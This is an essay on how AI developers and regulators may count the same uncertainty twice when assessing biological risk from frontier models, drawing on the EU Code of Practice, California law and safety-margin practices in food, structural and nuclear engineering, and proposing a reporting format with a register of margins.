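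A policymaker who doubts a risk estimate, but has no reason to think it is too low rather than too high, has no basis for a bias correction. She can widen her range, which may raise the mean even if the median stays the same. If an assessor has already widened the range for this reason and reported its mean, the policymaker should not raise the figure again.

Evidence can also seem stronger in a summary than in the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a "real-world uplift study" in which AI gave substantial help with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. The study was apparently Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which tested written plans, not laboratory work. The summary does say that larger studies are needed to confirm such results.

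### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks these models create, which it calls systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign as a way of complying, and the obligations took effect that August. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

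The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in English from the Future of Life Institute, requires every company it covers to examine the risk that a model could enable a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Its independent drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Under Commitment 3, a company analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. It also keeps monitoring the model after release. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a pair of ranges for probability and damage in euros, or just a word such as "moderate". The Code doesn't specify whether to report a mean, a median or an upper bound, so two companies with identical evidence could report figures as far apart as the 1 and the 40 in the earlier table of novices' extra successes.

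Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sets tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do, and explains how it will use them. When it applies the tiers, it must include a safety margin to account for the possibility that the model may improve after the assessment, that the tests may have missed something, and that people may get around the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify its size.

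Measure 4.2 lets the company proceed only if it has found the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again. It must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 both allow for future progress. Suppose a company expects new tools to add five points to a model's test score within six months. It includes those points in its safety margin and finds the risk acceptable. If it then adds another five points to the same total when it considers whether the risk will soon become unacceptable, it has counted the improvement twice.

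Recital (g), one of the principles that introduce the chapter (numbered 7 in the Future of Life Institute's copy), recognises the precautionary principle, particularly when scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Under it, companies should take current trends in research and adoption into account when they identify risks. The recital therefore affects which risks they examine, but it does not require them to raise a risk estimate or widen a safety margin.

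### Where the Code allows for under-elicitation

The Code's rules for testing and for the safety margin both address under-elicitation directly. A company may also allow for it in the risk estimate, which it makes after testing and before applying the margin.

| Part of the Code | What the company does | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2 (testing) | Uses the best available methods, at least matching the skill of likely attackers | A bias correction; a margin if testers go beyond attackers' skill |
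| Measure 3.4 (estimate) | Estimates probability and severity, and may allow for abilities the tests missed | A bias correction or a margin, depending on the evidence |
| Measure 4.1 (acceptance) | Includes a safety margin that takes under-elicitation into account | A safety margin |

Suppose a company treats a score of 80 or more on some test as an unacceptable risk. The model scores 56 in a quick first run and 66 after the evaluators improve the prompts and add tools, a bias correction of 10 points. The evaluators think a determined attacker might get up to 8 points more, so they add an 8-point margin. The total is 74, so the risk is acceptable.

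But suppose the evaluators have already added the 8 points and report 74 without saying so. The executive then adds the 8-point margin her company prescribes for under-elicitation, gets 82, and holds back a model that should have passed.

The same 74 could also lead the executive to release a model that should have failed. If 74 is the evaluators' best estimate but she assumes it already includes a margin, she will add nothing. With the proper margin, the total would have been 82.

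The Code does not prevent either mistake. Measure 4.1 gives under-elicitation as an example of what the margin should take into account, although companies are already supposed to minimise it under Appendix 3.2. The sensible interpretation is that the margin covers only what good testing may still have missed. The glossary supports this, because it defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, and a second allowance for the same error is not necessary. But a company could treat the examples as a checklist and add a fixed amount for each, however well it had tested. The Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission's AI Office chairs to help companies apply the Code consistently, could clarify this.

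Under Appendix 3.5, companies that can't find a qualified outside evaluator are supposed to consider the extra uncertainty this causes when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Much of that uncertainty is about whether the company's own testers missed some of the model's abilities, which the safety margin already covers.

The Code also lets companies do less testing of a model that is no more capable than one they have already found acceptable. The companies must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for errors in the comparison. But if evaluators tested both models the same way and missed about as much capability in each, the errors largely cancel out, and a full margin for under-elicitation would be excessive.

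The Code's reporting rules make double counting easier to find. A company must send the AI Office a Model Report that includes its risk estimates, its methods for eliciting the model's abilities, and details of its safety margins. An official could compare these to check whether the company allowed for the same uncertainty twice. But the Code does not require the company to state whether its estimate is already cautious, so the official might have to ask. The public may see only a summary with a high-level description of the results.

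### Margins that are missing

The available evidence suggests that companies use too little caution. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review of each stage of managing AI risks, compares AI practice with established standards and finds that developers "often fail to incorporate safety margins" that regulatory documents require. As a result, they don't account for errors in their assessments, unexpected changes in their models or safeguards that fail.

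The paper does not count these failures or cite evidence for this finding, so it is hard to know how common the failures are. A company may also be cautious without declaring a margin, as Anthropic was when it set a strict threshold for Claude Opus 4. Someone who looked only for stated margins could miss such caution.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also gives reasons to expect test results to be too low. Evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. If the company neither corrects for this nor adds a margin, its decision does not account for the error. This danger is at least as serious as double counting and has the same remedy, because a company that writes down each allowance will also notice when one is missing.

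Even a declared margin may be hard to interpret. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A plant with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 is at a tenth of the threshold for unacceptable risk.

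AI companies mostly define risk tiers by a model's abilities instead of by the probability of an attack. If a model scores 66 and the tier begins at 80, nobody knows how much less likely an attack is than it would be at 80. The same 14-point gap on another company's test could correspond to a different reduction in risk. The paper suggests that more consistent criteria would help, and notes that in aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

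### How much testing to require

A regulator worried about under-elicitation could ask for more testing instead of a larger margin. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, discuss how much testing EU law allows regulators to demand. Several of them work at the European AI Office but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

EU law requires a regulator's measures to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply these terms to tests. A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It is necessary if no less burdensome test would be equally informative, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of the information.

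They propose starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions, because a model that clearly fails simple tasks is unlikely to succeed at real ones. If the model does well, or the result is unclear, evaluators move on to more realistic and expensive tests until they are confident enough in their risk estimate. In their example of finding software weaknesses, the cheapest test points the model to the code containing a planted flaw, so failure is reassuring but success is only weak evidence of danger.

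Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing to test until evaluators are confident enough, which might seem to conflict with limits on testing. Applied this way, precaution leads to better evidence, and evaluators don't need to inflate their risk estimates.

Biology will be a hard case for this approach. Leading models already beat experts on many written questions, so written tests rarely rule out much risk, and the next step may be a laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants eight weeks, while the Code suggests that at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. A company that relies on written tests has to add a margin for what a trial might have shown. After a good trial, it needs a smaller margin. A regulator who demands the trial and still insists on the full margin for not having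 run one makes the company account for the same uncertainty twice.

A company that reduces its margin for under-elicitation after more testing can reasonably keep margins for other uncertainties. A trial with current tools can't show how much future tools will help, and it reveals little about how many people will attempt an attack.

### Rules in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and judge whether a model has reached them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The Act does not require a numerical estimate or a safety margin, so a company could comply by describing its assessment in words, with whatever caution it considered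 sensible.

The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Legislators were presumably thinking of companies that play down a danger, but a company can also mislead readers by adding a safety margin to its estimate without disclosing it. The Act probably could not be used against a company that raised its estimates in good faith, because it exempts statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

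No federal statute appears to require AI developers to estimate the biological risk from their models or to add a margin. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. Developers therefore have almost complete discretion under federal law, and they have more discretion under California's rules than under the EU's Code.

### Whether anyone has counted the same uncertainty twice

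No published case appears to prove that an AI developer and a government have both added caution for the same biological uncertainty. Proof would require the evaluators' best estimate, the amount they added to it, the decision-maker's margin and the reason for each. Published documents rarely contain all of these. The UK institute's public figures are comparisons with experts or with people using the internet, and California's law requires only a summary.

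Even the relatively detailed record for Claude Opus 4 does not prove double counting. Anthropic set a strict threshold and also wanted a gap below it. These two allowances appear to cover different uncertainties, but Anthropic did not report the size of either, so outsiders can't check whether they overlapped.

No case of double counting has been proven, but this is only weak evidence that it is rare, because unreported margins would hide it. Unreported margins also make it impossible to tell whether AI developers are too cautious overall or not cautious enough. The AI Office is better placed than the public to find out because it receives the Model Reports. It could ask a company whether its evaluators had already raised the risk estimate to allow for under-elicitation, and by how much.

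## Reporting rules that show each margin once

The EU's AI Office can ask a company whether its evaluators raised a risk estimate before its executives added a safety margin. Under a good reporting rule, every report would already include the answer. Food safety, structural engineering, nuclear safety and intelligence analysis all have rules that partly achieve this.

### Listing what a procedure already covers

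The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, adopted new rules on uncertainty after a year's trial. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out these rules. Assessors analyse the uncertainty and decision-makers determine what it means for the decision, much as in the Red Book.

The most useful idea for avoiding double counting is Benford and colleagues' distinction between standard and non-standard uncertainties. A *standard uncertainty* is one that an agreed procedure already allows for. For example, the toxicologists' factor of 100 covers differences between animals and humans and among humans, so an assessor who uses it doesn't consider those differences again. All other uncertainties are non-standard, such as those from a badly reported study, and the assessor has to evaluate them case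 by case. Benford and colleagues recommend that EFSA's expert panels publish a list of the standard uncertainties with each procedure.

An AI company could likewise write that its rule of acting on the 90th percentile covers chance variation in trials and disagreement among experts, but not tools that appear after the model's release. An executive who read this would know which margins she still had to consider. If toxicologists had recorded from the beginning what their factor of 100 covered, they might not have lost track of whether it included mixtures of chemicals.

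EFSA also wants its experts to *calibrate* a procedure before they use it repeatedly, by checking that it gives the protection decision-makers asked for. Biological attacks are too rare for evaluators to calibrate a whole risk estimate this way, but they could calibrate parts of it, for instance by checking how often their predictions of laboratory trial results were too high.

In their companion paper, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "conservative". It can mean that the true value is probably lower than the estimate (*coverage*), or that the true value could be far lower (*degree of uncertainty*). Two estimates that each have a 95% chance of being too high have the same coverage. But if one is twice the median and the other is 50 times the median, further research could reduce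 the second far more.

Calling an estimate conservative makes sense only if the decision-maker has chosen a quantity, a limit for it, and an acceptable probability of exceeding that limit. An assessor who leaves these out makes the choices for the decision-maker without telling her. By this standard, most uses of "conservative" in AI companies' documents are incomplete.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, recommends more separation than the Red Book did. Its *Working principles for risk analysis for food safety for application by governments* (2020) call for a functional separation of risk assessment and risk management "to the degree practicable". A version of the principles published by FAO, the UN food agency, says this separation is meant to protect the science, avoid confusion about who does what, and reduce conflicts of interest. It also says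 the two groups must still talk to each other.

Separating assessors from managers might stop an executive from pressuring her testers, but it wouldn't prevent double counting. Two departments that rarely talk are more likely to add the same margin twice than one person who does both jobs. The Codex rule that both groups document their work fully would help more, as would the advice in another FAO text that managers and assessors agree on value judgments and policy choices before the assessment begins.

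### Labels on safety factors

Structural engineers keep their safety margins separate within a single calculation. The 2002 edition of EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, starts from *characteristic values*, which are already cautious. For example, the characteristic strength of a material is usually the strength that 95% of it should reach. For an ordinary building, the designer then typically multiplies the load from people and furniture by 1.5 and divides the strength of the concrete by 1.5.

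Each of these *partial factors* combines smaller ones. The load factor combines one factor for loads above the characteristic value with another for errors in the model that turns loads into stresses. The strength factor combines one for weak material with another for errors in calculating resistance. Designers can multiply the loads by a further 1.1 for a building whose collapse would kill many people, such as a grandstand. An engineer can see that the 1.1 accounts for the crowd, so she has no reason to raise the other factors for it.

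The standard ties the factors to a single target for ordinary buildings, equivalent to roughly a 1 in 14,000 chance that a structural member fails in 50 years. Much of the confidence in the factors comes from long experience of buildings that stayed up. AI biosecurity has no such experience, so borrowing the numbers would be a mistake, but the labels and the fixed starting point are still useful. An engineer knows that her factor applies to the characteristic strength, not the average. A company that publishes a safety factor should likewise say whether it applies to a mean or a 95th percentile.

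To show that a reactor could survive an accident, nuclear engineers used to make pessimistic assumptions throughout the calculation. In *best estimate plus uncertainty* analysis, they instead model the accident as realistically as they can, estimate the uncertainty in the result, and compare the upper end of the range with the legal limit. US rules have allowed this since 1988 for accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. In those accidents, the metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

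Analysts often run such a simulation 59 times with inputs drawn at random. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95 to the 59th power, or just under 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the highest result is above the 95th percentile, and the plant passes if that result is below the limit. Everyone knows which percentile the analysts are using, so they can see the one place where caution was added. The simulations of biological uplift described earlier could work the same way, although nuclear engineers have the advantage of testing their models against experiments.

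*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (Safety Case Forum, 2015), a guide to the older approach written by UK nuclear operators, recommends that writers identify every "conservatism" and "optimism" in a document. It distinguishes caution that addresses an uncertainty from caution adopted for convenience, such as treating every radioactive source in a store as if it were the strongest. An AI company is also being cautious for convenience when it gives a new model the same protections as a stronger one to save testing.

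A label can also be wrong, since a figure called a best estimate may still contain safety margins. One nuclear operator routinely calculated both a worst case and a best estimate, and the two differed by a factor of around 200 for some radiation doses. Reviewers found so many cautious assumptions in the best estimate that they judged it suitably conservative by itself.

For calculations that multiply many quantities, the Safety Case Forum suggests using values near the 95th percentile for two of them and means for the rest. This works if the uncertainties are modest. With five independent lognormal quantities whose 95th percentiles are twice their medians, the shortcut gives a result about 11% above the true 95th percentile. If the 95th percentiles are 10 times the medians, the result is about 11 times the true value. Uncertainties in biological risk estimates are often that wide, so evaluators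 should calculate the combined range instead.

### Likelihood and confidence

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) asks analysts to say how likely an event is, and separately how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Confidence depends on factors such as source quality and the logic of the argument. An analyst might give an event a 30% chance but have low confidence in that figure because it comes from a single informant. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A National Intelligence University paper reports that senior officials were confused when analysts did so.

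Distinguishing an unlikely danger from thin evidence would help AI evaluators, because "may" and "cannot rule out" can mean either. Analysts must also state the assumptions a judgment depends on, and must not avoid a difficult judgment to reduce their risk of being wrong.

A statement of low confidence can lead to double counting if the evaluators have already widened their range because the evidence is poor. They should tell the executive whether they have done so.

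Evaluators should give numbers, because verbal scales are less useful here. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% on ODNI's scale but 5–10% on EFSA's, so a 16% probability is "very unlikely" on the first and "unlikely" on the second. Both scales are also too coarse for rare catastrophes. EFSA's lowest category, "almost impossible", runs from 0 to 1%. It would include a 0.9% annual chance of a biological attack, which is more than four times the 0.2% at which safeguards were worth buying in the earlier examples. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried adding percentages to two of its main product lines as early as January 1976, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*, an article published by the CIA.

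### A format with five parts

The format below is a synthesis of these precedents. No organisation appears to use all of it.

| Part | What it contains | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | A precisely defined quantity and a named statistic, normally the mean | Food safety |
| Range | The 5th and 95th percentiles, with a separate sentence on confidence | Nuclear safety and intelligence |
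| Bias corrections | The raw result, then each correction with its evidence | Nuclear safety |
| Register of margins | The size of each margin, the uncertainty it covers and who added it | Food safety and structural codes |
| Decision | The action, the threshold and any margin in the threshold | Food safety |

The evaluators write the first three parts, and the executive writes the last. Both record any margin they add in the register. Anyone who adds none writes "none", since a blank could mean that they forgot.

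Suppose a company tests a new model on 400 novices, who attempt a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. Half use the model and the internet, and half use only the internet. The task is completed by 50 of the 200 novices with the model and 40 of the 200 without it, so the raw uplift ratio is 1.25.

The evaluators know of two errors in their trials. In earlier trials, practised users' uplift ratios were 1.5 times those of beginners. Uplift on this stand-in task has also been a quarter higher than on longer, more realistic work, so they multiply the measured uplift by 0.8.

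| Estimate of uplift for practised novices doing realistic work | |
|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 1.25 |
| Correction for lack of practice | × 1.5 |
| Correction for the stand-in task | × 0.8 |
| Corrected median | 1.5 |
| Corrected mean | 1.56 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.94 to 2.4 |
| Probability that uplift is 2 or more | 16% |

The range follows a lognormal distribution and is wider than the trial alone would justify, because the corrections are uncertain too. The company treats a doubling of success as its capability threshold. As in the earlier example of precaution, strict safeguards cost $20 million a year. They avert an expected $100 million a year in losses if the model has reached the threshold and none if it hasn't, so they break even when the probability that it has reached the threshold is 20%.

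| Where the margin is | Size | Uncertainty covered | Added by | Removed when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | None | | Evaluators | |
| Threshold for action | 10% instead of 20% | Tools that people may attach after release | Executive | A trial has tested such tools |

The executive decides to apply the strict safeguards because 16% is above 10%. Without her margin, she would not have applied them. By the evaluators' estimate, the safeguards avert an expected loss of $16 million a year, so the margin costs the company $4 million a year. She can defend that cost or change her mind about it.

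Suppose a government institute reads the report and proposes multiplying the uplift by 1.5 because the novices had too little practice with AI. That would raise the estimated probability of crossing the threshold from 16% to 66%. The list of corrections shows that the evaluators have already made this adjustment. A critic who mistook the factor of 1.5 for excess caution and removed it would make the opposite mistake, lowering the estimate to below 1%.

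### Rewriting "cannot rule out"

The Safety Case Forum describes a store of radioactive packages that a ventilation system keeps cool. Specialists were asked whether the packages might release radioactive material if the ventilation failed. After four weeks they answered that they could not prove a release was impossible. The safety assessors therefore assumed that one would occur, and concluded that the store needed another fan with a separate electricity supply and a backup generator, as well as strict new instructions for its operators.

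Nobody went back to the specialists until then. It turned out that they had spent little time on the question, ignored the heat that the packages would lose by conduction, and assumed that nobody would ever restore the cooling. A fuller analysis showed that no release could reasonably occur.

"Cannot rule out" in an AI company's report can mislead in the same way. It describes what the testers failed to show, and a reader can't tell how hard they tried. In the invented evaluation, the company might have written, "We cannot rule out that the model meaningfully assists novices." With the new format, it could write:

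> There is a 16% probability that the model at least doubles practised novices' success in realistic laboratory work, compared with the internet alone. This is above the 10% threshold at which we apply strict safeguards. The estimate contains no safety margin. We included one in the threshold by setting it below our break-even point of 20%, to allow for tools that people may attach to the model later. Our confidence in the estimate is low because the corrections come from a few small trials, and the range already allows for this.

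The new version is longer, but a regulator could ask for it whenever a company uses doubt as a reason for a decision.

More analysis isn't always worth doing. The Safety Case Forum points out that if the store had met its safety criteria even with a release, nobody would have needed to consult the specialists again. Similarly, if a company would apply strict safeguards at any probability above 5%, and its testers are sure the probability is at least 15%, it can report that and stop testing.

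### Objections to the format

Benford and colleagues argue that evaluators who find the 16% far too precise for the evidence should widen it to a range. A range of 10% to 33% is still enough for an executive who acts at 10% to decide. An executive who acts at 20% can't decide from that range, but she has learned that more testing might be worthwhile. If the evaluators can't exclude any probability from 0 to 100%, they should report that they can't reach a conclusion.

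Benford and colleagues also have a good reply to assessors who say that an uncertainty is impossible to quantify but probably minor. Anyone who can call it minor knows something about its size, so they should include at least a rough allowance for it in the probability. If they know nothing about its size, they should describe the uncertainty, state what they have assumed about it, and avoid words like "negligible".

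A simple calculation can combine two uncertainties when there are few data. Suppose there is less than a 10% chance that the concentration of a chemical in food exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that someone eats more than 0.2 kilograms of the food a day. Then there is less than a 15% chance that their intake of the chemical exceeds 2 milligrams a day, even if high concentrations and high consumption tend to occur together. An evaluator who doesn't know whether two uncertainties are related can use the same method for the difficulty of a task and the number of people attempting it.

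A second worry is that some details of a biological evaluation could help an attacker. The Codex principles call for documentation that is open to all interested parties "while respecting legitimate concerns to preserve confidentiality". Publishing the size of a margin and the name of whoever added it is rarely dangerous, but describing the uncertainty behind it might be, if the description names a step that the company's filters don't cover. The company could instead publish "a possible gap in the filters" and give the details to a regulator. Because vague descriptions make overlapping margins hard to find, someone with access to the full register, such as the EU's AI Office, would have to check it for overlaps and publish the result.

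Journalists and ministers will also quote the central figure and omit everything else. EFSA's experience is mildly encouraging, since the head of its risk assessment department said in *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’* that risk managers in areas such as plant health found explicit uncertainty analysis helpful. But this is the agency's own account, and risk managers are more patient readers than most. The best defence is a headline sentence that is hard to misuse. Readers could take "a 16% risk" to mean the chance of an attack. "A 16% probability that the model at least doubles novices' success" is harder to misread, and if someone quotes it without the range, the reader still has a best estimate with no hidden margin.

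People can also game the register, most easily by calling a margin a correction. In the example, the factor of 0.8 for the stand-in task reduces the probability from 41% to 16%. A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could invent such a factor, and cautious testers could inflate the 1.5. Outside reviewers should check the corrections first and treat any factor without evidence as a margin if it raises the estimate, or as an optimism if it lowers it.

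Someone might also use one margin several times. The Safety Case Forum warns that plant managers may answer each in a series of unexpected problems by pointing to the same conservatism, until it is used up. If the AI company discovers after release that people have attached a new tool to its model, and says the margin in the threshold covers this, it can't point to the same margin again when someone finds a way around its filters. A register should record what each margin has already been used for. Companies could also adopt ODNI's requirement that analysts explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, which would show if a correction changed just before a launch.

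The most serious objection is that the format could make people less safe. Suppose the company's old rule was to apply strict safeguards whenever the 95th percentile of uplift was 2 or more. In the invented evaluation that figure is 2.4, so the old rule would have required strict safeguards. If the company switches to the new format and the executive acts at the break-even point of 20%, the company will drop those safeguards without having learned anything new about the model.

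This need not happen, because an executive can translate the old rule exactly. If the 95th percentile is above 2, there is more than a 5% chance that uplift is above 2, so the old rule amounted to acting at 5%. The company should enter 5% as its threshold on the day it changes the format, record the difference from 20% as a margin, and lower that margin only after someone has decided to. If nobody can say what the margin was for, the company should review it before deleting it, since it may have been compensating for something the tests leave out.

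Translation is harder if the caution came from the choice of assumptions rather than a percentile. In that case, evaluators can analyse the same data both ways for a while and publish both results.

### Common standards for biological safeguards

Several groups have proposed common reporting standards for biological risk from AI, but none of these standards centres on safety margins. In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for describing chemical and biological tests in AI companies' model reports. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers what the tests measure, how evaluators run them, and how the results inform decisions. A register of margins would fit naturally in the part on decisions.

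*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each contained useful details that the others lacked, which suggests that companies could publish more without much difficulty. An earlier forum post, *a call for a quantitative report card for ai bioterrorism*, proposed giving language models a numerical report card on biosecurity.

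In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which has not gone through formal peer review. The report says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It makes seven recommendations, including that companies test their safeguards against shared benchmarks and report how easily people can get around them. One candidate benchmark is *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse risky biological requests.

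GovAI also wants companies to report how often their safeguards block harmless requests. This would expose a margin that is otherwise hard to see. If a company's filter blocks anything with a 1% chance of being dangerous, when its own estimate of the harms involved would put the threshold at 5%, the difference is a safety margin. The burden falls on the biologists whose requests the filter blocks. An executive who knew how many harmless requests the filter blocks at each threshold could work out how many more it blocks because of the margin.

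Another recommendation is to assess safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, because the public version and a version for business customers may have different filters. Separate figures also keep regulators from counting the same weakness twice. Some companies might prefer the simple and cautious approach of reporting the weakest version's result for all of them, but a regulator could then add a margin for weak filters that the result already reflects.

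GovAI's most ambitious idea is to combine the results into overall "safeguard levels", which would show whether a model's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. These could be convenient for legislators, but they carry the same danger as any single score. Someone has to decide how much a good filter makes up for weak monitoring, and they can be as cautious as they like because there is little evidence to guide them. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by function but makes no claim about which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure safeguards' resistance to new attacks.

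GovAI also recommends that the required safeguards become stronger as uplift rises within a capability tier. The company would then use the uplift estimate to choose a safeguard level. If the evaluators and the designers of the safeguard levels both assume that a model is more helpful than its tests suggest, the company will allow for under-elicitation twice. Each safeguard level would therefore need its own entry in the register, recording the uplift its designers assumed and whether that figure was a mean or an upper bound.
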